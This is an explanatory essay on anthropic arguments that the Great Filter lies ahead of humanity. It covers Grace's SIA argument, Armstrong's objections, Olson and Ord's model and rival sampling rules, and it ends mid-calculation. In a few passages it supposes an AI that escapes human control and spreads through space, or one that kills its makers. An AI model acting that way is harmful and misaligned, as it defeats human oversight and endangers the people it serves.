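# Objections to the anthropic argument that the Great Filter lies ahead of humanity

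## The Great Filter and Grace's 2010 argument

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that a given lump of dead matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson inferred its existence from the apparent absence of any such civilisation. Nobody knows how much of the filter lies in humanity's past, for example at the origin of life (an early filter), and how much lies in its future, for example in a war that nobody survives (a late filter).

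In *SIA doomsday* (March 2010), Katja Grace, then an undergraduate at the Australian National University, argued that our existence is evidence about those proportions and that it points to a large late filter. The argument belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and find themselves where they do. It is usually called the SIA doomsday argument, after the self-indication assumption on which it rests.

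### From an empty sky to a filter

Hanson noted that life on Earth has filled almost every niche it could reach, and that in a competitive population only a few individuals need to try a new one. He expected the same of technological civilisations. Even if most of their members stayed at home, some would settle other planets and then other stars, and a million years, which is short by cosmic standards, would be ample time to begin. Settlers would also change their surroundings in ways we could see. For instance, a civilisation that turned its asteroids into orbiting solar collectors would visibly change the light of its star. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, and lifeless physics accounts well for the planets, stars and galaxies they do see. So apparently none of the roughly billion trillion stars in our observable past has produced a lasting expansion.

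Hanson divided the path to such an expansion into nine steps: the right star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present position, and the expansion itself. At least one step must be far less likely than it looks, yet specialists have a plausible account of each. Biologists can sketch how cells and brains arose without much luck, and technological optimists see no great barrier to star travel. If the biologists are wrong, humanity has already got past the unlikely step. If they are right, civilisations like ours have arisen many times and almost all of them have failed to spread. Hanson therefore concluded that a radio signal from another civilisation would be bad news.

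A human-stage civilisation is one at about our present level of technology that has not spread beyond its own planetary system, and q is the probability that such a civilisation goes on to expand through space. A large late filter means a small q, but not necessarily extinction, since a species could survive indefinitely without leaving its planetary system. Even a small part of the filter falling after the human stage would make q small, because the chances of passing successive steps multiply. Hanson (2010) calculates in *Beware Future Filters* that, with more than 10^20 visible stars and no visible expansion, a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, is enough to push q below one in a hundred.

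Hanson showed that the fossil record is mostly a poor guide to how hard the early steps were. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone who tries will fail. Among the rare people who succeed, the two hardest locks take on average about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and the one-hour lock takes 0.20. We have likewise passed every step so far, so we can infer little about how hard the hard steps were from the time evolution took over each one.

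Hanson thought that most of the filter probably consisted of biological steps. In his illustration, eleven steps, each passed by one candidate in a hundred, would be enough to explain why we see no other civilizations, and our own survival was only one of the eleven. But the absence of visible civilizations constrains only the filter's total size. Grace's argument addresses how the filter divides between past and future.

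### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

A prior is the probability you give a hypothesis before considering some evidence, and a posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. To get the posterior, you multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to one. The dispute in anthropic reasoning is over how to do this when the evidence is "I exist".

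Grace introduced the problem with a fair coin. If it lands tails, one person comes into existence, and if it lands heads, two people do. The question is how likely it is that the coin landed heads, if you know only this set-up and that you exist.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. The heads world has two such observers and the tails world has one, so the probability of heads is 2/3. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of actual observers, called your reference class. If that class is all people, the draw yields a person whether the coin landed heads or tails, so you learn nothing about the coin and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

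Now suppose you learn that you were the first person to appear. That was certain under tails and had a probability of 1/2 under heads. Someone using SSA raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone using SIA had favored heads and now lowers its probability back to 1/2.

The physicist Ken Olum (2000) defended SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* by comparing two experiments. In both, a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand are placed in a set of rooms. If the experimenter draws the occupants at random from a large pool of volunteers, everyone agrees that finding yourself in a room is strong evidence that there are a thousand. If the experimenter promised you a place whatever happened, finding yourself in a room is no evidence either way. Olum argued that existence is like the random draw, because nobody was guaranteed to exist. In *The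 Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković saw no reason why merely reflecting on your existence, before considering any evidence from biology or astronomy, should make you believe in more observers.

SIA's main attraction in 2010 was that it defeated an older argument for pessimism, the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter originated and John Leslie developed. That argument starts from birth rank, your position in the sequence of all humans. In Olum's version, about 60 billion people have lived so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. SSA treats you as a random draw from all humans, which makes your rank a thousand times more probable given the smaller total. A prior of 10 per cent for the short history then becomes a posterior of about 99 per cent. But SIA first multiplies the odds of the long history by a thousand, because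 it contains a thousand times as many people you might have been. The two factors cancel exactly, so the probability of the short history stays at 10 per cent. Bostrom and Ćirković credit Dennis Dieks with the idea and later authors with the proof that the cancellation is exact.

Anyone who adopted SIA could therefore ignore birth rank and estimate extinction risk in the ordinary way. Grace's result was surprising because it derived a doomsday argument from SIA, which had seemed to prevent one.

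### Grace's three worlds

Grace's example has three possible worlds with equal priors. Each contains three planets, and a planet can pass through three stages: simple life, a human-stage civilisation, and a civilisation that has spread through space. Exactly one planet per world reaches the last stage, reflecting that expansion seems possible but must be very rare. The worlds differ only in how far the other two planets get.

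| Where the filter lies | Planets with simple life | Planets reaching the human stage | Planets whose civilisation expands | Total | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Before expansion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Each planet at each stage counts as one unit of population. SIA first weights the worlds by their total populations, 3:5:7. Because we are at the human stage, we then multiply each weight by the fraction of that world's units at that stage, which is 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 respectively. The result is 1:1:3, the ratio of the numbers of planets that reach our stage in each world. The probability of the late-filter world therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

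The effect grows quickly as the number of planets rises above three. Suppose each world has N planets, one of which still reaches the last stage. The late-filter world then has N human-stage civilisations and the other two worlds have one each, so the late-filter world's posterior is N/(N + 2), or 99.8 per cent for a thousand planets. Our own prospects fall as a result. Across the three worlds, N + 2 planets reach the human stage and three of them go on to expand, so the average q is 3/(N + 2), or about 0.3 per cent for a thousand planets. Before the weighting, the average was roughly two thirds, because in two of the worlds every civilisation that reaches our stage succeeds.

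Four assumptions carry this result, and it is easy to see what each contributes by removing it. Without SIA, one might ask only whether a world contains at least one human-stage civilisation. All three do, so all three would stay at 1/3. (Under SSA the answer varies with the reference class.)

The worlds must also contain the same number of planets. If the world whose filter comes before life had N times as many planets as the late-filter world, N of its planets would reach our stage, and SIA would give the two worlds equal weight.

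The empty sky rules out a fourth world, one with no filter, where every planet passes through all three stages. SIA alone cannot distinguish this world from the late-filter world, because both have the same number of human-stage civilisations. SIA only makes it more probable that the early steps are easy. The argument also needs the empty sky to infer that, if the early steps are easy, the late ones are hard.

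Finally, the count assumes that observers with experiences like ours live only at the human stage. Suppose the one planet at the last stage in each world also had M populations that wrongly believed they were at the human stage. The ratio would become (1 + M):(1 + M):(N + M), which would again be close to 1:1:1 if M were much larger than N.

SIA cancels the argument from birth rank but not this one. Grace, in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*, traced the difference to what we know about our own position. Exactly one person has your birth rank however long history runs, so the possible worlds differ only in how many other people they contain. SSA divides by the total population and SIA multiplies by it, so the two cancel. With the filter, we don't know how many observers are in our position, because we don't know how many planets have reached our stage. SIA gives more weight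 to worlds with more civilisations at that stage, and no other factor offsets this.

### The thesis and its reception

Later in 2010 Grace completed an honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, which applied SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning to the filter. Under full non-indexical conditioning, you take into account everything you remember but ignore which observer you are, so a world becomes more probable the likelier it is that somebody in it has exactly your experiences. More people like you make that likelier, so the results usually resemble those of SIA. Grace found that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raise the expected risk of human extinction, while SSA does so only for some parameters. In a summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* (2010), Grace explained that SSA enlarges only the filter steps between stages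 whose inhabitants belong, at least partly, to the reference class.

The statistician Radford Neal had reached a related conclusion in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), using a model in which civilisations can interfere with one another. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. Let q, as before, be the chance that a civilisation spreads, though Neal also counted those that only make themselves known. Let V measure how many places and times others could have reached us from. The expected number of interfering species is then qpV, and the probability that someone like you exists, undisturbed, and sees no sign of other civilisations is p × exp(−qpV). This probability rises as q falls, so your existence is some evidence that q is small.

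The evidence was modest in Neal's calculation, which covered a single factor that contributes to q, such as the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. The factor's average fell from 0.111 to 0.097 with V at 0.1, to 0.093 with V at 1, and to 0.089 with V at 10. These drops, of at most a fifth, are much smaller than the one in Grace's example. Much of the difference comes from the starting assumptions. Neal's factor had a 95 per cent prior range of about 0.04 to 0.25, whereas the three worlds allow q to be only 1 or 1/N. Neal therefore described the pessimism as milder than that of the birth-rank argument, and dependent on one's beliefs about physics, biology and sociology.

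Hanson had relied on SIA to dismiss the birth-rank argument. In response to Grace's argument, he reported in *Very Bad News* (Hanson, 2010) that he had "drastically" raised his estimate of existential risk and was much more eager to see refuges built. Stuart Armstrong also accepted the argument at first, but soon withdrew his support in *SIA won't doom you* (Armstrong, 2010), arguing that the model leaves out time. By November, with the thesis finished, Hanson still thought almost all of the filter was most likely behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, though he was not willing to bet the future on it. That position is much weaker than N/(N + 2) would suggest, and he did not say how much his estimate had changed.

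A late filter has to prevent visible expansion, so not every catastrophe qualifies. Grace (2010), in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, pointed out that an artificial intelligence that escaped human control and spread through space would have passed the whole filter, whatever happened to its makers. We see no trace of such a system elsewhere, so SIA makes that outcome less likely, just as it makes peaceful expansion less likely. Hanson agreed. His remaining candidates for a late filter included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian government that ends growth, though none seemed very likely to him on other grounds.

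Grace concluded in the thesis that we must consider human extinction more likely if we are confident that one of the main competing rules is correct, even if we cannot tell which. In the original post, Grace made the bolder claim that even if the steps behind us look about as hard as the steps ahead, most of the filter is probably still to come, and a civilisation in our position should expect not to get through it.

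## Armstrong's objections on timing and priors, and the 2021 calculation

Armstrong's post objected to Grace's argument on two grounds, timing and priors, and ended by inviting someone to do the calculation properly. Eleven years later, in 2021, a physicist and a philosopher did a calculation close to the one he had asked for.

### What difference the date makes

Armstrong pointed out that how strongly an empty sky suggests a filter depends on the galaxy's age. A civilisation that arose by a fluke two thousand years after its galaxy formed would probably be the first, so an empty sky would give it no reason to suspect a filter. A civilisation that arose after a trillion years and still saw nobody would have overwhelming evidence of one. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so we could be neither, and Armstrong argued that SIA should therefore count only civilisations that reach our level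 at about our time. SIA then favours worlds with many such civilisations, but we can't infer from that what happens to them next.

Grace replied in the comments that the argument needs only evidence from the past. If many civilisations are reaching our stage now, and the proportions have been much the same for a long time, then many reached it earlier, and none of those has visibly spread. Whatever stopped them probably still exists.

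Armstrong thought the weak point was the inference from many civilisations now to many civilisations earlier. Life everywhere might take several billion years to get started and then meet no filter, so the galaxy could now be full of civilisations at our level that haven't yet had time to spread. He granted that such a world is very unlikely, but SIA makes it less so. Another commenter found this explanation rather desperate, since the density of civilisations would have to rise sharply at almost exactly our own time.

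If knowing the date narrows the set of observers who could be you, knowing everything else about Earth narrows it much further. Brian Tomasik raised this objection in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*. No other planet in the observable universe shares Earth's history, so any hypothesis on which you exist contains just one planet where you could be, however many others are inhabited. SIA then seems to give no reason to favour hypotheses with more inhabited planets. Tomasik later withdrew the objection because it compares only hypotheses that already include you. Suppose there are four planets, and you will exist if Earth has life. The chance that Earth has life is 1/4 if only one of the four does, and 1 if all four do. Your existence therefore favours life on all four by four to one, the same ratio you would get by counting inhabited planets.

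Taking the date into account also shrinks the count in every world, but the ratios between worlds stay the same unless the mix of civilisations changes over time.

### The choice of prior

Armstrong's second objection was that SIA favours worlds with many human-stage civilisations wherever their filters lie, so the result depends on the worlds we start with. He described four, labelled X, Y, A and B.

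| World | Filter | Human-stage civilisations | Prior weight (out of 30) | Weight after SIA (out of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Early | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | Early | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | Late | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| B | Late | 2 | 9 | 18 |

SIA doubles the weights of Y and B. The early filter's share rises from 3/30 (10 per cent) to 5/41 (about 12 per cent), so here SIA slightly improves our prospects. If X and Y swap priors, the share stays at exactly 10 per cent.

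SIA multiplies the odds of an early filter against a late one by the average number of human-stage civilisations in early-filter worlds divided by the average number in late-filter worlds. Armstrong's early-filter worlds average 5/3 and his late-filter worlds 4/3, so the odds of an early filter rise by a factor of 5/4, from 3:27 to 5:36. In Grace's three worlds, the late-filter world had by far the most human-stage civilisations, so the odds shifted towards a late filter.

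Grace replied that Armstrong got his result by making the early-filter worlds bigger. She compared his example to drawing numbered balls from one of two urns, one with odd and even numbers and the other with only odd ones. Learning that number 17 was drawn ought to make the odd-only urn about twice as likely. But if the possibilities are two or four draws from the mixed urn, and one or two from the odd-only urn, then with equal priors you expect the same number of odd balls from each, and drawing 17 is no evidence of which urn was used. One could use this trick to avoid learning from almost any evidence. Grace maintained that, for a world of any given size, SIA makes a late filter more likely.

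Armstrong did not accept this. He answered that the effect depends on the prior of X relative to Y and of A relative to B, and that nothing guarantees these relative priors have the values Grace's argument needs.

Another commenter complained that none of the four worlds contains a filter after our stage. In A and B the filter comes before life, and in X and Y it comes between life and intelligence, so the effect Grace described could not appear. Armstrong said he had left out later stages deliberately, because we cannot apply SIA to civilisations that we know are not at our stage and time.

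The example proves that SIA alone does not imply a late filter. But it is a poor guide to what SIA implies for priors that people actually hold because, as one reader objected, we have no reason to expect larger worlds to have earlier filters. Armstrong did not claim to have refuted the argument. He suspected that an analysis of the reasonable priors would show that SIA still raises the chance of doom, but only slightly.

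### Olson and Ord's calculation

The physicist S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord worked through one such class of priors. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, replaced Grace's handful of worlds with a model of the expanding universe. Human-stage civilisations appear in it at random places. Some of them start to spread, and each of those fills a growing sphere of galaxies. The model has three unknowns:

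- γ (gamma) sets how often human-stage civilisations appear in unoccupied space, per cubic billion light years per billion years.
- q, as before, is the probability that a human-stage civilisation goes on to expand.
- v is the speed of that expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. Olson and Ord gave every expanding civilisation the same v, assuming that all of them would run into the same practical limit.

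A fourth quantity, s, measures how much of the past could have affected us. It is the sum of all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now, with more weight given to periods when more civilisations were likely to appear. Olson and Ord based those weights on the rate at which Earth-like planets form, with a delay of several billion years for evolution, and obtained an s of about 1,268 in the matching units.

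A civilisation spreading at speed v covers only v³ of the volume that light would cover. The expected number of expanding civilisations with time to reach us is therefore γqv³s. Since they appear independently, the probability that none has reached us is exp(−γqv³s). The number of observers like us, who appear now and in unoccupied space, is then proportional to

γ × exp(−γqv³s).

SIA multiplies the prior by this quantity, which meets Armstrong's demand about timing because it excludes everyone who lives at another date. If γ is very small, hardly any civilisations arise, and if γ is very large, earlier civilisations have already taken the space.

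Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, derived a weight of the same form in a separate model of self-reproducing probes, and calculated how few launches would fill the universe. If probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could have launched 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launching galaxy in a million would be enough to fill half the universe by today. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Kipping assumed that observers arise in proportion to launches, which holds q fixed, so his model does not address the late filter. It does show why a universe crowded with civilisations like ours needs a very small q to stay mostly empty.

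The calculation still needs a prior for γ, whose value nobody knows even roughly. Olson and Ord considered every order of magnitude from 10^10 down to 10^−100 equally plausible. The density of this log-uniform prior is proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front of the exponential and leaves exp(−γqv³s). Integrating over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s). Because s is the same in every world, it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. So P(q), the prior for q, becomes P(q)/q, and P(v) becomes P(v)/v³, each rescaled.

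Our date entered the calculation only through s, so it cancels as well. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, had already found that the cosmological details cancel in this way when he estimated how often expanding civilisations appear.

The reason is that each value of q sets a limit on γ, about 1/(qv³s), above which newcomers find almost no free space. If q is ten times smaller, the limit is ten times higher, so ten times as many civilisations can find themselves in our position.

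### Where the shift weakens or disappears

We can apply this result to our own future only if we assume that q has not changed. Olson defended that assumption by arguing that local events almost entirely determine whether a civilisation expands, whatever the cosmic date. This is close to Grace's reply that the filter has probably not just moved.

The model also excludes Armstrong's slow-starting universe, because it fixes in advance how the appearance of civilisations varies over time. This exclusion matters a lot because if no civilisation could have started early enough to reach us, s would be close to zero, no amount of expansion would limit γ, and SIA would strongly favour such a universe.

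The case against a slow-starting universe has to come from astronomy. Kipping points to Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth, so rocky planets evidently existed when the universe was less than 3 billion years old. If evolution on one of them had taken as long as it did here, a civilisation could have arisen more than 6 billion years ago. If the universe did start slowly, there must be some reason why that never happened.

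Olson and Ord identified two further cases in which your priors on q and v do not shift. If you are certain from the start that either q or v is practically zero, then γqv³s stays near zero even at the highest γ, and expanding civilisations never crowd anybody out.

The range of γ must also be wide. Its lower end must be well below 10^−3 and, if q could be as low as 10^−4 and v as low as 0.1, its upper end must be well above 10^4. Olson and Ord thought the upper figure unremarkable because our own supercluster, about half a billion light years across, contains roughly 100,000 galaxies.

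Armstrong's point about priors still applies to the power of q. If we gave equal weight to equal intervals of γ, instead of to equal orders of magnitude, the same integral would turn P(q) into P(q)/q². A prior density that fell as γ^(−3/2) would give P(q)/√q. If we knew that human-stage civilisations were so rare that γs was far below one, expansion would be unlikely to have reached us whatever the value of q, and P(q) would not change. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on a prior that gives meaningful probability to civilisations like ours being common.

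### How far q moves

Under P(q)/q, the new mean of q is the harmonic mean of the prior, which is one divided by the average of 1/q. The examples that follow apply Olson and Ord's formula to priors chosen for illustration.

Someone who gives even odds to q = 0.8 and q = 0.4 starts with a mean of 60 per cent. The formula doubles the odds of the lower value, which reduces the mean to 53 per cent. If the two values are instead 0.5 and 0.01, the mean starts at 25.5 per cent. The formula then multiplies the odds of the lower value by fifty, which raises its probability to 98 per cent and reduces the mean to about 2 per cent.

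So Armstrong's guess that the effect is minor is about right for people if the values of q they consider plausible all lie within roughly a factor of two of each other, but it is badly wrong for anyone who takes seriously the possibility that almost no civilizations get through.

In the model, the shift reverses only if humanity begins to expand through space. That success would multiply P(q)/q by q and restore the original prior. Olson and Ord remark that by then the estimate would be useful only for predicting the fate of other civilisations.

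### Failing to expand and dying out

A small q need not mean extinction, since civilisations might survive and stay at home, but Olson and Ord concluded that this possibility cannot explain the whole shift. They split q into independent factors, such as the probability q₁ of surviving until the technology for expansion exists and the probability q₂ of expanding given survival. The same derivation then divides the prior of each factor by that factor. Every independent cause of failure therefore becomes more probable if all human-stage civilisations have to face it, but the result does not cover dangers peculiar to humans.

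They inferred that we must raise our estimate of near-term existential risk. That follows, but the rise may be very small, because each factor shifts only as far as our uncertainty about it allows. Suppose you think the probability of survival is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, and the probability that survivors expand is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. Your mean probability of expanding then falls from about 20 per cent to 1.5 per cent, but your mean probability of surviving falls only from 80 per cent to about 79 per cent, since nearly all the uncertainty was about whether survivors expand. The formula gives a large rise in extinction risk only if you already gave some real weight to the possibility that almost every civilisation dies.

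Some disasters also do not change q. Olson and Ord's model counts the expanding AI that Grace had discussed as a successful expansion, and Grace put several other dangers in the same class in the post *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. Uploaded minds might leave humanity behind, a repressive state might still colonise the stars, and a slow erosion of values need not prevent expansion. Grace also excluded any disaster that would destroy the whole observable universe at once, such as vacuum collapse, because we would not be here if one had stopped an earlier civilisation.

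An AI that killed its makers and did not spread into space would count as part of a late filter. But to account for much of the filter, AIs that kill their makers would have to arise in a great many civilisations and almost never spread. A single one that did could fill a large region of space.

### A test through the speed of spacecraft

The formula for v is derived in the same way as the formula for q, and it leads to a prediction that engineers could check. Suppose you give equal probability to a universe in which the fastest practical expansion speed is 0.1 and one in which it is 0.9. Dividing by v³ favours the slow universe by 729 to one, which raises its probability to 99.9 per cent. Olson and Ord therefore predicted that fast spacecraft would be surprisingly hard to build. They argued that if high speeds began to look practical, something would be wrong with their cosmology or their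 use of SIA, and the prediction of higher existential risk would lose its support too. If high speeds looked less and less practical, the risk would become more urgent.

The strength of this test depends on how thoroughly astronomers have already searched. Light travels faster than any spacecraft, so we should see expanding civilisations before they arrive, especially slow ones. By Olson's earlier calculation, the expected number in view is 1/v³ − 1, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This gives 999 for v = 0.1 and less than one for v = 0.9. Seeing none is therefore evidence against the slow universe.

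If surveys would have detected a fraction f of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, and have found none, the prior for v is divided by v³ + f(1 − v³) instead of by v³. In the even-odds example, the slow universe's probability drops from 99.9 per cent to 88 per cent if f is one tenth, and to 63 per cent if f is one half. A perfect survey returns it to 50 per cent, and SIA then makes no prediction about speed. Olson and Ord left open the value of f for present-day astronomy. Unless f is small, the success of a fast spacecraft would be little evidence against SIA.

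Finding nobody does not constrain q in the same way, because an empty survey limits the product of γ and q. The factor 1/q remains after we integrate over γ.

Olson and Ord gave Breakthrough Starshot as an example of a project that could test the prediction. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016, with the aim of using powerful lasers to push tiny probes to a fifth of the speed of light. The default prediction from SIA was that the project would meet frustrating and unforeseen difficulties, and that its target speed would prove close to the practical limit for any civilisation, at least for very long missions.

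The project has since stalled. Scoles (2025), in *Voyage to Nowhere*, reported that it had quietly disappeared. The project's executive director confirmed by e-mail in Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* that it was "on hold" and that parts of it might pass to others. According to heise online's *Starshot*, Milner provided far less than the 100 million dollars he had promised.

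In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), James Benford disputed reports that Starshot had been cancelled. He says the organisers paused the project in 2024 to restructure it and seek wider support. The first phase was meant to find out whether beam-driven flight faced any fatal obstacle and whether credible solutions existed, and Benford considers that goal met.

None of this counts as a result for Olson and Ord's test. The recorded difficulties are mainly about money and organisation, which do not affect how fast a mature civilisation could travel, and nobody has yet built the full laser array or the sail. Even a successful flight would be only a partial test, because a tiny probe that flies past a star at a fifth of the speed of light is much easier to make than a craft that crosses between galaxies, slows down and builds copies of itself.

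## Rival sampling rules, reference classes and anthropic decision theory

Grace's three-worlds argument and Olson and Ord's formula both follow SIA in multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the number of observers who could be you. Many philosophers think this step is a mistake. If it is, the strength of the remaining case for a large late filter depends on what replaces SIA.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

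The best-known objection to SIA is a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Physicists have two theories of the universe, and the evidence favours neither. One implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The physicists plan a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. In a harsher version, the evidence comes to favour the first theory by a thousand to one, but the philosopher still bets on the second, loses, and mortgages the house to bet again.

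Grace's argument has the same structure. With ten billion planets in each world, evidence that favoured an early filter by a million to one would still leave the late-filter world ten thousand times as probable as either alternative.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, concedes that this is a bad result but argues that SSA has worse ones. Suppose Earth lies at the known centre of a universe that is either small or large. SIA then favours neither size, since we know we are not among the extra observers further out. But under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, we would be a smaller fraction of a larger universe, so now the follower of SSA bets the house against the physicists. (Knowing our location doesn't help with the filter, because any of the extra human-stage civilisations could be ours.)

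SSA can make you confident about a fair coin that has not been tossed yet. Suppose you are the only person and you wear a red jacket. If the coin lands tails, God will create a million more people in blue jackets, and if it lands heads, he will create nobody. Under SSA you should be almost certain of heads, since tails would make you a very unusual member of your reference class. Carlsmith finds this harder to accept than strong opinions about cosmology. He also doubts that any attractive rule avoids the Presumptuous Philosopher. If having two observers rather than one should double a hypothesis's weight, it is hard to see why having a trillion should not multiply it by a trillion.

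One can accept that reasoning and still be less confident than the philosopher in the story. Someone who gives SIA a 90 per cent chance of being the right rule, and SSA 10 per cent, might average the two rules' results and so give the larger universe a probability of only about 90 per cent.

In *The Noonday Argument* (2021), the astronomer Brian Lacki rejects both SIA and SSA. He objects that SIA would require us to start by thinking a galactic future some 10^20 times more likely than extinction in 2100, and nobody reasons that way. Under SSA, he argues, the odds against such a future are so extreme that if astronomers discovered a galaxy-spanning society, we would have to conclude that they had faked the data.

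Infinity is a more serious problem for applying SIA to the filter. Carlsmith thinks the best version of SIA makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like you. But then every surviving hypothesis has infinitely many, and you can't use SIA to determine which has more. One could compare densities instead, as Olson and Ord in effect do with γ, but that method has its own difficulties. Carlsmith defends SIA but therefore advises caution about its real-world implications, including the late filter.

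### The three worlds under SSA

SSA weights each of Grace's worlds by the share of its reference class that is at our stage. If the class includes only human-stage civilisations, that share is 100 per cent in every world and the probabilities stay the same. If all three stages count equally, the shares are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, and the probability of a late filter rises from 33 to about 45 per cent.

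An expanding civilisation might contain a million times as many people as one confined to its home planet. Nearly everybody in each of the three worlds would then live at the last stage, and the three totals would be almost equal. The share of people at our stage would therefore be roughly proportional to the number of human-stage civilisations, which is the number SIA uses.

| Rule and reference class | Late filter, 3 planets per world | Late filter, 1,000 planets per world |
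|---|---|---|
| SSA, human stage only | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, all stages counted equally | 45% | 60% |
| SSA, all stages, a million times as many people at the last | 60% | 99.8% |
| SIA | 60% | 99.8% |

Choosing the broad class also brings back the older doomsday argument. If we add a world in which three planets reach the human stage and none goes further, half of that world's units of population are at our stage, compared with about three in a million in the late-filter world, where one civilisation expands. So SSA favours the world without expansion by more than 100,000 to one. SIA favours neither world, because each has three human-stage civilisations.

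A follower of SSA can get almost any answer by choosing a suitable reference class, and Carlsmith argues that nobody has given a good reason to prefer one class to another. In his example, God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, the probability of heads is 1/11, and if they don't, it is 1/2. The same problem arises in deciding whether to include beings who might live in a spacefaring civilisation a million years from now. Lacki reports no consensus on the right class, or even on whether there should be only one.

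Limiting the reference class to observers who have exactly your evidence fails in a simple case, though it would seem to be the least arbitrary choice. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, all ten get red jackets, and if it lands heads, only one does. You see that your jacket is red. That is ten times as likely under tails, so your probability for heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/11. But if your reference class contains only people in red jackets, you were certain to have one, so your probability stays at 1/2.

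### Leaving our existence out of the calculation

Another option is to draw no conclusion from our existence, because in a large enough universe somebody like us exists whether civilisations are common or rare. The empty sky is then the only evidence, and how much we can learn from it depends on how plausible an early filter was to begin with.

Let r be the prior probability that the early steps are hard enough to explain the empty sky by themselves, and let L be the prior probability that a late filter would explain it. If the two are independent, and if a sky with neither filter would certainly not look empty, the probability of a late filter after we look is

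L / (r + (1 − r)L).

If L is 10 per cent, the empty sky raises the probability of a late filter to 92 per cent when r is 1 per cent, but only to 18 per cent when r is 50 per cent.

In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord estimated how common civilisations are by combining the scientific uncertainties about each step. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, their prior gave a 38 per cent chance that the observable universe currently contains fewer than one civilisation. If r is 38 per cent, the probability of a late filter in the example rises from 10 to 23 per cent, far less than it would under SIA.

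New evidence that the early steps were easy would lower r and so make a late filter more likely, without any anthropic rule. A second, independent origin of life on Mars would be such evidence. Earth's own timetable is harder to interpret, and not only for the reason Hanson illustrated with his locks. Hanson and three co-authors argued in 2021 that, because Earth has about a billion habitable years left, evolution probably had to pass between three and eight very unlikely steps. The more such steps there are, the later in a planet's life a civilisation tends to appear.

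The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this inference already uses SSA, with a reference class of observers on planets habitable for about as long as Earth. If the class also includes planets that stay habitable for much longer, our early arrival on a short-lived planet favours a single hard step, because with many hard steps most civilisations would arise on the longer-lived planets, far in the future. So even our estimate of how hard the past steps were depends partly on the choice of reference class.

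Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, gives a more principled reason for not counting observers. Suppose someone makes two copies of a person and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can know every physical fact about the experiment without knowing which copy she is. No physical process assigned her to one body rather than the other, so there is no objective chance for her credence to match. Adlam concludes that no way of dividing credence between observers in the same world is rationally compelling, although some ways of dividing it between whole worlds may be.

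Adlam thinks one consequence is that waking up in the Sleeping Beauty problem should not change the probability you give to heads. In that problem, a coin toss determines whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of the first waking. By the same reasoning, Grace's three worlds would each keep a probability of 1/3.

Carlsmith objects that people who refuse to make any such update also fail to learn from the red jacket when ten people exist either way. The same problem arises in ordinary science. If the universe is large enough for somebody to make every possible observation, including mistaken ones, the mere fact that somebody made ours is not evidence for any theory. To learn from our observations, we have to assume that they are fairly typical, which requires some way of distributing credence over observers.

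### Anthropic decision theory

Adlam also argues that when people bet on which observer they are, the credences they use merely encode their goals. Stuart Armstrong had already built a theory on a similar idea. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), which revises his 2011 proposal, he asks which decision you should make instead of how probable it is that you are one observer or another.

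Suppose a fair coin is tossed. One person is created if it lands heads, and two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy, at price x, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The two people in the tails world will reason the same way, so they will both buy or both refuse. Armstrong calls such decisions linked.

A total utilitarian adds up everybody's welfare. Tails brings two gains of 1 − x and heads one loss of x, so the expected value is

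½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

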